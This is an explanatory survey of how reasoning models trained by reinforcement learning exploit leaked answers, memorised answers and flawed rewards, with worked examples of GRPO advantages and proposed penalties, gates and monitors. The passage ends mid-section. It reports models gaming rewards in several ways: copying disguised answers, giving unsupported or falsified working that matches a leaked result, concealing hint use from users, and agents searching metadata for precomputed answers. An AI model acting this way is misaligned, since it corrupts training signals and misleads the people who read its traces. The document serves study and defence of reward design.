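# Leaked answers as reward hacking in the training of reasoning models, and the defences against them

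## Rewards for reasoning text and what counts as a leaked answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, such as a chain of steps, before it answers. This text is called a *trace*, a term that also covers explanations and hints that one model writes to help another. The model that writes a trace is the *trace writer*. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Some scoring rules reward the trace directly, and others reward it through the answer that follows. Under many of these rules, the easiest way to get a high score is to put the answer in the trace without working it out.

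### How the training works

For each problem, the model produces several complete attempts, called *rollouts*, with some randomness so that they differ. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known case, the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model wrote 16 rollouts per question. For mathematics, a simple program compared each rollout's final answer with the *reference answer*, which was stored in the training data, and gave a reward if they matched. A second reward went to rollouts that put their reasoning between the required tags. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

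The rewards still have to become changes in the model. DeepSeek's method for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same question and gives it an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 rollouts are right. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the text in the right rollouts and lowers it for the text in the wrong ones. A cap on the size of each update and a term that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself limit the changes.

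In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the model copied the right answer, training reinforces the sentence where it did so as much as it would have reinforced a line of algebra that worked the answer out.

Under GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a group in which every rollout earns the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group contains both successes and failures as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's success rate on the question and G is the number of rollouts. With a 1% success rate and 16 rollouts, the chance is about 15%. Most groups on the hardest problems are therefore wasted, although the model could learn the most from them. This gives developers a strong motive to give the model hints,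 or the answer itself.

### What the reward pays for

The simplest reward is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, whatever the reasoning trace contains.

A *likelihood reward* scores a reasoning trace by how probable it makes the reference answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, have the model write only the trace, then append the reference answer and compute the probability the model assigns to it. If that probability is 80%, the reward is 0.8. When only one string of text counts as correct, this equals the average outcome reward the trace would receive over many sampled answers. The method is useful in subjects like law or healthcare because it doesn't need a program to check answers, which is hard to write for those subjects.

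The reward can also depend on the quality of the reasoning. A *process score* is a grade for the trace, usually from another language model, which may grade the whole text or each step. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that process scores are appealing because an outcome reward arrives only at the end of the response, so it gives little indication of which step led to it. But a learned grader can consistently miss some kinds of error. Guo and colleagues kept such graders out of their reasoning training because they had seen models exploit them in large-scale runs. Later, for general tasks, they used learned reward models based on human preferences, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

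That kind of exploitation is *reward hacking*, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) describe it as a gap between the proxy reward that training optimises and the true reward, which the developers care about but often cannot compute. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which the reward went to whichever answer most rollouts agreed on. After 846 training steps, the model worked sensibly towards 68.4 grams on a chemistry question, then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same on a physics question. All the rollouts earned full reward because they agreed on 0.

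Papers on reasoning use "hacking" for at least three things, and a figure for one is little evidence about the others. A model may copy an answer that its developers showed it. It may exploit a stray hint or a flawed checker, as the model that always answered 0 did. Or a grader may give high marks to a wrong derivation, which *H$^2$R* (2026) counts as hacking even though it need not involve a leaked answer.

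### Three traces for one sum

A *leaked answer* is an answer, or a decisive part of one, that a trace states but does not derive. In one example problem, a school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 15 pencils, and the task is to find how many are left. The reference answer is 69.

| Kind of trace | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Derivation | Seven boxes of 12 make 84 pencils. 84 − 15 = 69, so 69 are left. |
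| Answer, then justification | The answer is 69. This fits, since the school bought several boxes and then gave some pencils away. |
| Bare copy | 69. |

The derivation contains the answer but isn't a leak, because a reader could still work out the number from the rest of the text if the 69 were covered up. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) uses a broader definition, dating "answer leakage" from the first point at which a trace reveals the correct answer, derived or not. That suits the paper's purpose, which is to find out when a second model, reading part of another model's trace, becomes able to answer. (On AIME problems, 94.5% of the second model's first correct answers came at or after that point.) But if this definition were used to identify a training fault, every finished solution would count as a leak.

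The bare copy is a leak, since the text derives nothing.

The trace that gives the answer and then justifies it is harder to judge. The justification in the example above is empty because it would fit 59 or 70 equally well. But if it had continued "because 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 15 = 69", the trace would contain the whole derivation in the wrong order, and a reader couldn't tell whether the model calculated 69 or already had it and worked backwards. The early position of the answer doesn't settle this either. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answer appeared in the first fifth of 47.4% of traces when the model had seen it beforehand and had to reason towards it, and of 26.6% when the model had seen only the problem.

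In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) propose judging a step by whether it establishes the answer independently or only shows that a candidate is compatible with some of the conditions. Trying out possible roots of an equation is fine where trial is an accepted method and the check is conclusive, but recalling an answer and checking it against one condition is not fine when other answers are still possible. By this test, the empty justification fails and the version with the arithmetic passes, although it is still unclear where the 69 came from.

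A leak needn't include the final answer. Xia and colleagues contrast two hints for a student model stuck on an equation. The first, "Try factoring the left-hand side", suggests a strategy the model might have found for itself. The second gives the factorisation, x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3), and so does the critical step for the model. Their rules exclude any hint that gives away key intermediate computations, and the number 84 in the pencil problem would probably count as one.

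### How the answer gets into the trace

An answer leaks most directly when developers show it to the model that writes the trace. Lee and colleagues describe a common way of making training data in which developers sample traces and keep those that end in the correct answer. Where none do, they give the model the reference answer and ask for a trace that arrives at it. Traces written this way are *answer-conditioned*, while those written from the problem alone are *answer-blind*. Hint-writing systems can work similarly. In Xia and colleagues' system, the hint writer sees the question, a failed rollout and a full reference solution. The solution is *privileged information*, meaning that it is available in training but not in use. If such a hint writer is rewarded when another model succeeds, it can increase its reward by passing on the answer.

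Sometimes the prompt or environment accidentally contains the answer. Wang and colleagues simulated this by putting the correct answer in front of each mathematics problem, disguised as a problem ID. A small Qwen2.5 model (one of Alibaba's open models) trained with an outcome reward learned to copy the number, and failed when the researchers removed or changed it. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hidden hints like this from open ones, such as a prompt stating that "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is" a given number.

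Models that can open files and run programs have many more places to find an answer. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests such models, 24% of the observed exploits used leaked answers or revealing metadata. In one trace, the model noticed a metadata folder beside the logs it was supposed to analyse, guessed that the folder held precomputed summaries, and reasoned that checking there first would be better than scanning hundreds of megabytes. Wang and colleagues mention a case outside laboratory set-ups in which coding agents found the solutions to a benchmark's software problems by looking at later changes to the same code.

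The model may also have memorised the answer already. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of competition-style questions. The model reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6% without seeing the full question. The corresponding figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero, so by far the most likely explanation is that it had memorised the test questions.

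Reinforcement learning can lead a model to recall answers it has memorised. Wu and colleagues found that even random rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, partly because the model was adapting to the expected format, but did not reliably improve its score on freshly generated arithmetic. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of a Qwen model trained with incorrect rewards. After training, the model assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers, but its predictions of the text as a whole were worse. They traced the recall of answers to a few middle layers, where scaling particular units up or down strengthened or weakened the effect.

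A model with none of these sources and no derivation can only guess. A guess earns the reward a quarter of the time on a question with four options and hardly ever when the answer is a long number. Ren and colleagues found that problems with short, easily checked answers were especially prone to shortcuts. Before proposing an answer, one model they examined wrote that it would "bet on a small solution I missed".

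### Why it matters

A model does not learn a method from a trace that copies its answer. Lee and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the model's own traces for the same set of problems, one on traces written without access to the answer and the other on traces written with it. Every trace in both sets ended in the correct answer, so a check on final answers would have passed them all. The first copy scored 95.1% on MATH-500 and 71.7% on AIME problems, while the second scored 78.9% and 44.4%. This was training by imitation, not reinforcement learning, and the damage depended heavily on the wording of the instruction to use the answer.

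Copying also inflates measured progress, as with the memorised MATH-500 questions. Ren and colleagues report that, across leading models, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers marked correct came from invalid shortcuts. These figures cover more than leaked answers, and some of the shortcuts seem legitimate. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the product's sixth root and tested nearby numbers until the product matched. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, the result is certain, and the only reason to call the method a hack is the view that the problem was meant to test something else. However, the automatic judge caught only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts had identified in a sample, so by the experts' standard the figures are too low.

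Traces can also mislead people who read them to check on the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking text but not in the answer that a user would see. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. A trace can also contain false working that matches a leaked answer. Wang and colleagues used a problem that asks for the number of ways to arrange seven books on a shelf, and the prompt gave away the answer, 48. The trace ends by multiplying 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 and states the result as 48, although the product is 96. A reader who skims the working could miss this error because the final answer is correct.

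Researchers have proposed four main remedies. The first is a *penalty*, which is subtracted from the reward when a leak is suspected. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) applies one when a rewritten question makes the reference answer suspiciously easy to predict. The second is a *gate*, a condition that must be met before any reward is given. In *H$^2$R*, good reasoning scores add no reward unless the final answer is correct. Third, Lee and colleagues propose withholding the reference answer from the trace writer, so that there is nothing to copy. Fourth, Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both focus on detection, using *monitors* that inspect rollouts for signs that the model had settled on its answer before doing the reasoning.

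## How each kind of objective can be satisfied by a leaked answer

In the published likelihood methods discussed below, the trace writer normally can't copy the reference answer because it doesn't have access to it. The writer sees the question, or the text so far, and the training program uses the answer only afterwards, to compute the reward. (The model may still have memorised the answer, or the prompt may contain it by accident.) When the writer has no access to the answer, the same formulas instead reward guessing early and sticking to the guess. Outcome rewards and process scores can also be high for an answer that the trace doesn't support.

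### Likelihood rewards for a writer that sees only the question

Let q be the question, t the trace and a the reference answer. VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues described earlier, uses the probability of the reference answer as the reward:

reward = P(a | q, t)

Each training update reinforces traces with above-average rewards. It also trains the model to give the reference answer after the trace it has just written, with a weight equal to the reward.

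Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 30% before any reasoning. If it writes nothing useful, it earns a reward of 0.30. If it opens with "The answer is 12" and sticks to that, it earns close to 1 when the guess is right, which happens about three times in ten, and close to 0 otherwise, so guessing also averages about 0.30. A derivation that raises the probability to 60% earns twice as much. But training compares individual traces, so a trace with a lucky guess scores higher than one with the derivation, and the update makes the same opening more likely next time. Over many passes through the same questions, a model could learn the answers this way without learning how to reach them.

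Zhou and colleagues gave their models little opportunity to memorise the training answers. Training ran for 3,000 to 4,000 steps of 16 questions each, roughly one pass through a set of about 61,000 questions. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, rose along with the average probability of the reference answer (the correlation was 0.82), and memorising training answers would not have produced that. Zhou and colleagues raise reward hacking as an objection to the rival approach, in which a second language model checks the answers and the first can learn to fool it.

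An older method uses the logarithm of the same probability. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Are Hidden Reasoners*, introduced LaTRO, in which the reward is:

reward = log P(a | q, t) − β × log [P(t | q) ÷ P₀(t | q)]

P₀ is the model before training, so the second term penalises traces that the original model was unlikely to write, and β sets the size of the penalty. The model that writes the trace is again given only the question. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, LaTRO improved accuracy by an average of 12.5% over the starting models.

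The logarithm penalises wrong guesses heavily, so a writer that can't see the answer earns less on average by guessing early. In the example above, not guessing earns log 0.30, or about −1.2. If a correct guess leaves the reference answer with a probability of 99% and a wrong one leaves it with 1%, guessing earns about −3.2 on average, because each wrong guess earns −4.6. The penalty doesn't deter a writer that can see the answer, since it never guesses wrong.

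Zhou and colleagues also object that LaTRO trains the model to give the reference answer after every trace with equal weight, however bad the trace. If the reasoning ends with a total of 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, the update still pushes the model to answer 6. VeriFree gives such a trace little weight because the trace makes 6 improbable. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that equal weighting teaches the model to give answers that don't match its reasoning. If they are right, a model could learn to disregard its own trace even when the answer was never leaked to it.

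### Rewards for improving on no reasoning

Perhaps a trace that adds nothing should earn no reward. Two methods try to ensure this by subtracting the score the model could have achieved without a trace.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes its reward by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. In the paper's example, token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 have a product of about 0.006 and an average of 0.54. Raising the first probability to 0.05 increases the product fivefold, to about 0.032, but the average only to 0.55. Averaging therefore makes the reward steadier for long answers. Switching back to the product lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%.

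But averaging also pays for traces that barely help. In the first case above, the whole answer has a probability of less than 1%, and the trace still scores 0.54. RLPR therefore subtracts a base score:

reward = average token probability with the trace − average token probability without it

The method raises any negative result to 0. The writer sees only the question, so the easiest way to get a reward is again to guess the answer early. Here even a partly correct guess gets some reward, because it makes some of the answer's tokens more probable.

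Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, apply a similar idea to ordinary documents. The model reads part of a text, writes a short thought and then predicts the next token:

reward = log P(next token | text, thought) − log P̄(next token | text)

P̄ comes from a lagging copy of the model that writes no thought and moves 0.1% of the way towards the current model after each step. The model writing the thought hasn't seen the next token, so the simplest way to earn reward is to write only a prediction of that token. A correct prediction earns little if the token was obvious. When the lagging copy already gives the token a probability of 90%, a thought can earn at most about 0.11, compared with 2.3 when the copy gives it 10%.

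Hatamizadeh and colleagues say the lag is partly meant to reduce reward hacking. They argue that a frozen copy would fall too far behind the model, and that a copy with no lag would push the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. Their own update formula makes this hard to accept. Like GRPO, RLP compares the rewards of several attempts, in this case thoughts at the same point in a text. The lagging copy contributes the same number to each reward, so it cancels out and can't change how one thought ranks against another.

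RLPR's base score also cancels out under GRPO, except where the floor at 0 gives the same reward to all traces that made the answer less likely. Subtracting the base score does seem to help, since removing this step lowered performance on TheoremQA by 2.7 percentage points. But it can't protect against copying, because a copied answer would show the largest improvement over any base score. *NOVER* (2025), which presents another likelihood method, omits this kind of comparison on the grounds that GRPO's normalisation already does much the same thing.

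The main text of *RLPR* doesn't discuss hacking, but it compares the reward with human judgements of right and wrong responses, using 50 prompts from each of two datasets. On general questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a specially trained verifier scored 0.69. RLPR's reward scored higher than both, even when a very small model computed it. However, the responses came from an existing model that had not trained on this reward. The test therefore shows how well the reward separates right from wrong in ordinary attempts, but gives little evidence about attempts by a model that has learned to exploit it.

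### Rewards by rank and by count

NOVER scores a trace by *perplexity*, which falls as the reference answer becomes more probable:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the answer's tokens ÷ [1 + log(trace length)])

Each rollout is then scored against the others for the same question. On tasks with one correct answer, only the rollout with the lowest perplexity earns the main reward. A second reward, for efficiency, rises with the number of other rollouts that are both longer and higher in perplexity. An output without the required tags gets neither reward.

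Dividing by trace length gives the model an incentive to pad the trace, though the efficiency reward creates the opposite incentive. With an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, the perplexity falls from about 1.11 after a 50-token trace to 1.07 after a 500-token one, even though the answer is no more likely.

*NOVER* reports hacking more openly than most papers. When training used only the main reward and a reward for correct tags, some models produced very long, garbled outputs. Others almost stopped reasoning and wrote little more than a keyword, such as the name of the problem's subject. The paper attributes these failures to a growing mismatch between the model in training and the copy that computes the perplexity. Updating the copy regularly helped, and with the efficiency reward and the tag condition as well, training ran for more than 200,000 steps without either failure. But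 *NOVER* tracked the problem mainly by output length, which would not reveal a trace of normal length that opened with a guess.

Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, deal with creative writing, where the reference is a whole piece of text. Part of their reward depends on how a rollout ranks within its group by the probability it gives the reference text. The other part counts moments of apparent reflection. A step counts if it contains a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and the reference text is more probable after it than before:

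reward for reflection = tanh(count ÷ τ)

The tanh function levels off, so the first few steps add the most reward. A count equal to the constant τ gives a reward of 0.76, and twice that count gives 0.96. Jiang and colleagues chose tanh to discourage long, redundant traces. They also count improvements without measuring their size, so that a model can't gain reward from random swings in probability.

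The counting rule can still be exploited, because it gives full credit for even a tiny improvement and no penalty for a step that makes the reference text less likely. Without knowing the answer, a model could take a wrong step, write "wait", go back to where it was and be rewarded for the correction. When Jiang and colleagues trained with the reflection reward alone, the model scored 68.6 on one creative-writing benchmark, compared with 72.9 for the full method. They suggest that such a reward may encourage superficial overthinking.

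### When the writer can see the answer

Some systems give the trace writer the answer. In Reinforcement Learning Teachers, for example, one model is given a question and its solution and writes an explanation for a student model. Training can similarly push query refiners, which rewrite questions to make them easier for another model, to put the answer in the text. In these cases, a likelihood reward encourages copying as long as the model that computes the probability is given the trace but not the answer. If that model also had the answer, it would give it a high probability after any trace, so no trace would have much of an advantage.

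The following numbers are an illustration, not experimental results. A writer that can see the answer produces four traces for the same question. One is an honest derivation, one gets part of the way, one is wrong and one copies the answer. Each trace's reward is the probability of the reference answer given that trace. The four rewards have a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of about 0.351. The last two columns show the results if the reward is instead the logarithm of that probability, as in LaTRO without its second term, or if only the best trace earns a reward, as in NOVER's main reward.

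| Trace | Reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage with a log reward | Advantage if only the best trace earns a reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest derivation | 0.60 | +0.33 | +0.59 | −0.58 |
| Partial derivation | 0.30 | −0.53 | −0.02 | −0.58 |
| Wrong derivation | 0.05 | −1.24 | −1.61 | −0.58 |
| Copied answer | 0.99 | +1.44 | +1.03 | +1.73 |

Training reinforces the copy most under all three rules. With the plain probability, the copy's advantage is more than four times that of the honest derivation. The logarithm narrows the gap because it spreads out the low probabilities. The winner-takes-all rule is the harshest on the honest derivation, which gets the same advantage as the wrong one.

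The copy also lowers the honest derivation's advantage. Without the copy, the honest derivation would have an advantage of +1.26 in a group made up of the other three traces. If the model starts copying more often and a second copy replaces the wrong derivation, the mean reward rises to 0.72 and the honest derivation's advantage falls to −0.41. Training would then make honest reasoning less likely, even though it still raises the chance of a correct answer.

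Some features that look like safeguards would increase the reward for leaking if the writer of the trace had the answer. NOVER's efficiency reward would reward a bare copy a second time, because the copy would be both shorter and more predictive than every honest trace. OPERA's counting rule would favour leaking the reference text in pieces, with a "wait" before each one, over copying it all at once. Neither paper applies its reward to such a writer, so this is not a criticism of their results, but it is a reason to be cautious about borrowing the formulas.

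### Outcome rewards

An outcome reward ignores the trace, so a model can write anything there without losing reward, as long as it still answers correctly. If the model can already tell the answer from the question, deriving it in the trace earns nothing extra. If it can't solve the problem, a guess with a 5% chance of success earns 0.05 on average, while admitting failure earns 0.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied how much the trace contributes to the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, with outcome rewards on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can check. They measured two properties of the traces before and after training.

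The first was *causal importance*. The researchers cut off the trace after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared its answer probabilities with those after the full trace. The score is the average distance between the two probability distributions, calculated with a standard measure. If the answer is just as likely after the first token as after the last, the score is 0.

The second was *sufficiency*. They deleted the answer from the trace and showed the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. If it gave the same answer both times, they counted the trace as sufficient. The test is generous, because a trace can point to the answer without containing every step.

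Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Traces therefore often lost their content under outcome rewards, though not always. Both properties rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a matrix manipulation task, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues made the result much more convincing by also training the same model to answer directly, with no trace. On the tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both ended below 0.15, direct answering was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than reasoning first. On the other tasks, reasoning first was 18 points more accurate. So in the first group, the model had learned to work out the answer internally, without relying on its trace. No answer had been leaked to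 the model, but reading its trace would have been much like reading a justification attached to a copied answer.

Two fairly simple changes reduced the problem. The researchers took eight tasks on which both scores had been near zero and, before reinforcement learning, trained the model to imitate example traces from OpenAI's o3-mini with the final answers removed. With 64 or 512 examples, causal importance after reinforcement learning was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without any examples, and accuracy was also higher. Adding either of the two scores to the outcome reward also improved the traces and left accuracy about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by repeating the question in the trace, which would give the second model everything it needs. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

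Ren and colleagues examined finished models on harder problems. They count a solution as a hack if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the reasoning being tested with a method experts wouldn't accept there. In one case, a model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck on the tension analysis, wrote "let's recall known fact", stated that the curve was a parabola and added a two-line justification. It received full credit because the answer was right.

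To measure how common this is, Ren and colleagues had people with PhDs in mathematics, physics and chemistry label 300 solutions. They used some of the labels to tune the instructions for a panel of three language models, which then judged 3,528 solutions by majority vote. No model judged its own work. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. It missed many hacks and flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean.

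The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition covers only correct ones. Part of the increase comes from weaker models that attempted only the harder sets. Among the strongest versions of each model family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%, so the rate still rises with difficulty, but less steeply.

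The range of 8.2% to 44.1% given earlier covers the competition and expert problems together. The models at the two ends differ greatly in ability:

| Model | Correct answers | Hacks among all solutions | Hacks among correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
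| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% |

A shortcut's effect on training depends mainly on how often it earns the reward. The table implies that about 43% of Claude Opus 4.7's shortcuts led to a correct answer, compared with 42% of its clean solutions, so an outcome reward would not have favoured derivation. GPT-4.1 took shortcuts far more often, but only 7% of them succeeded. The form of the answer probably also affects the hack rate, which was 16% on PHYBench, where answers are often formulas, and 42% on the mathematics problems in Humanity's Last Exam.

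Ren and colleagues also told the models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy on a set of hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of solutions that were both correct and clean fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Forbidding shortcuts mostly produced refusals rather than more proper derivations, which suggests that the models took shortcuts because they lacked the ability to solve the problems properly, not because shortcuts were convenient.

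Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning may have caused this behaviour, because guessing and checking always earns at least as much reward as giving up, and an outcome reward is the same whether the model found the answer by search or derived it. They say a controlled training experiment would be the natural next step. Their comparison of successive model versions gives the conjecture only mixed support. The hack rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% across three versions of GPT and from 20.7% to 13.4% across three of Gemini. In the Claude Opus series it fell from 50.3% to 20.4%, then rose to 35.2% with version 4.8. One might expect the rates to climb if outcome rewards steadily produced more hacking, but developers change many things between versions and may have trained against shortcuts, so the comparison can't show whether reinforcement learning was the cause.

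### Process scores

A process score depends on the reasoning itself, so it should expose an unsupported answer if the grader notices that a step is false or missing. It is much easier to recognise text that resembles a derivation. The pencil problem from the previous section, where the correct answer is 69, could receive this trace: "Seven boxes of 12 make 94 pencils. After removing the 15 given away and the 10 counted twice, 69 are left." The product is 10 too high, and the double count is made up to bring the total back to the leaked answer. The subtraction is correct, the wording is confident and the final answer matches, so a grader will catch the error only if it multiplies 7 by 12 or checks where the 10 came from. A grader that can see the reference answer may be more lenient because the ending is correct.

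How a system combines the grades for individual steps can make this worse. Suppose a trace has nine trivial but true steps and one unsupported jump to the answer. If each true step scores 1 and the jump scores 0, the trace averages 0.90, while an honest derivation of four steps with one slip averages only 0.75. Adding more trivial steps would raise the first trace's average further. Using the lowest grade instead of the average removes the benefit of padding, but then a single slip reduces the honest derivation's score to 0, and the grader still has to recognise the jump.

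Ren and colleagues found this weakness when they compared an early version of their automatic judge with human experts. The judge tended to assess whether the text looked rigorous, while the experts checked whether the model had done the essential work. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

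Checking each step for errors did not reliably separate hacks from honest solutions. Ren and colleagues tried a step checker on 226 solutions with correct answers, about half of them hacks. It found no errors in 14.7% of the hacks and flagged 53.0% of the honest solutions, usually for small mistakes. A numerical search can be free of errors and still avoid the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Used as a training reward, such a checker would often penalise honest work and let some shortcuts through.

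*NOVER* reports an experiment in which a model trained against judges that checked answers rather than reasoning, so it offers only indirect evidence about process scores. Before training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 20.7% on a set of general questions. Training with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a lenient judge reduced this to 3.8%, because the model learned to give vague ideas that the judge would accept in place of precise answers. Giving the judge a stricter prompt resulted in a score of 21.6%, hardly better than no training. A verifier built for the task did better, at 30.0%, but the model learned to exploit it too, by sketching the first few steps and inviting the verifier to finish the calculation. The verifier would then solve the problem itself and give the model the reward.

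## The case for making leaks unprofitable through the reward

If a model leaks answers because leaking raises its reward, the obvious remedy is to change what the reward measures. Once a copied answer gets no more reward than a bad trace, training should remove copying without separate policing. Developers who write a rule against leaks have to anticipate every form a leak can take, such as a number spelled out in words. A reward that measures the right thing removes the benefit of every form. A model that gains nothing by leaking also has no incentive to hide its leaks.

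Such a measurement is hard to find because it has to give a low score to "The answer is 69" and a high score to the working that leads to 69, although both make the answer obvious to a reader.

### Subtracting what the explanation gives away

The idea is older than today's reasoning models. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, wanted to judge the explanations that language models give for their own answers. They considered an explanation good if it helped an observer, in this case another language model, to predict what the first model had answered. (The "answer" here is therefore the model's own, right or wrong, and not the reference answer.) Since an explanation that simply states the answer makes this trivial, they trained the explaining model with a reward that has a subtraction in it:

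reward = α × P(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) × P(answer | explanation alone)

The subtracted term penalises leaks because a bare answer is just as informative without the question. In the pencil problem, with α at 0.5, "The answer is 69" earns nothing because the observer gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.99 with or without the question. "Multiply the boxes by 12, then subtract what was given away" is useless without the question. If it raises the probability to 0.60 with the question and 0.05 without it, it earns 0.275.

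But a complete derivation also gets almost no reward. Anyone who reads "7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 15 = 69" can predict the answer without the question, so the formula scores the full working like a copy and favours incomplete explanations. With the numbers above, the copy also becomes the better choice again once α exceeds about 0.71.

Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time on one set of questions and 97% on another, but they did not think this made the explanations bad. They therefore evaluated explanations with the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score. To calculate it, they sorted explanations into those that gave away the answer on their own and those that didn't, measured how much the explanations in each group improved the observer's accuracy over the question alone, and averaged the two results.

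Training with the subtraction had modest effects. In one case, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.58% to 75.21%. Under the more stable of two training methods, only one of the four changes in LAS score was statistically significant. The other method, reinforcement learning, was unstable and lowered the score in two of its four runs.

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the LAS score worked poorly when explanations leaked the answer. The score was undefined when every explanation in a set gave away the answer, because the non-leaking group was then empty. Sentences that merely combined the question with its answer also scored higher (0.131) than relevant facts collected by people (0.024).

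RORA, the proposed alternative, first trains a very simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone. This model is too weak to follow reasoning, so the words it relies on are probably giveaways. RORA then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, trains a larger model to ignore the differences, and measures how much the explanation still helps that model predict the answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, human-collected facts scored 0.115 on their own and 0.119 with a sentence stating the answer added. That sentence alone scored 0.038. Without the steps that discount giveaways, both explanations containing the sentence scored 0.673.

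Both methods are dated, because they relied on short questions and on models much smaller than today's. RORA evaluated finished explanations and was not a training reward. Using it as one would be impractical, because it needs several newly trained models for each set of explanations, and the explanations change at every training step.

### Reinforcement Learning Teachers

The best evidence for fixing the reward comes from Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. At the Japanese company Sakana AI, they trained a teacher model with 7 billion parameters to write explanations from which a student model could later learn by imitation. The teacher sees both the question and a full written solution, so nothing stops it from copying. The reward has two parts:

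reward = student score − λ × mismatch penalty

For the student score, a student model reads the question and the explanation, and the training program computes the log-probability that the student assigns to each token of the solution:

student score = average log-probability + 0.01 × lowest log-probability

This part alone is an ordinary likelihood reward, and copying would maximise it.

The mismatch penalty asks whether the explanation follows naturally from the question. At each token of the explanation, the program compares two sets of predictions for that token. One comes from the teacher, which has the solution in view. The other comes from the student, which has only the question and the explanation so far. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predictions agree and large when the teacher is confident of a token that the student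 considers improbable:

mismatch penalty = average divergence + 0.01 × highest divergence

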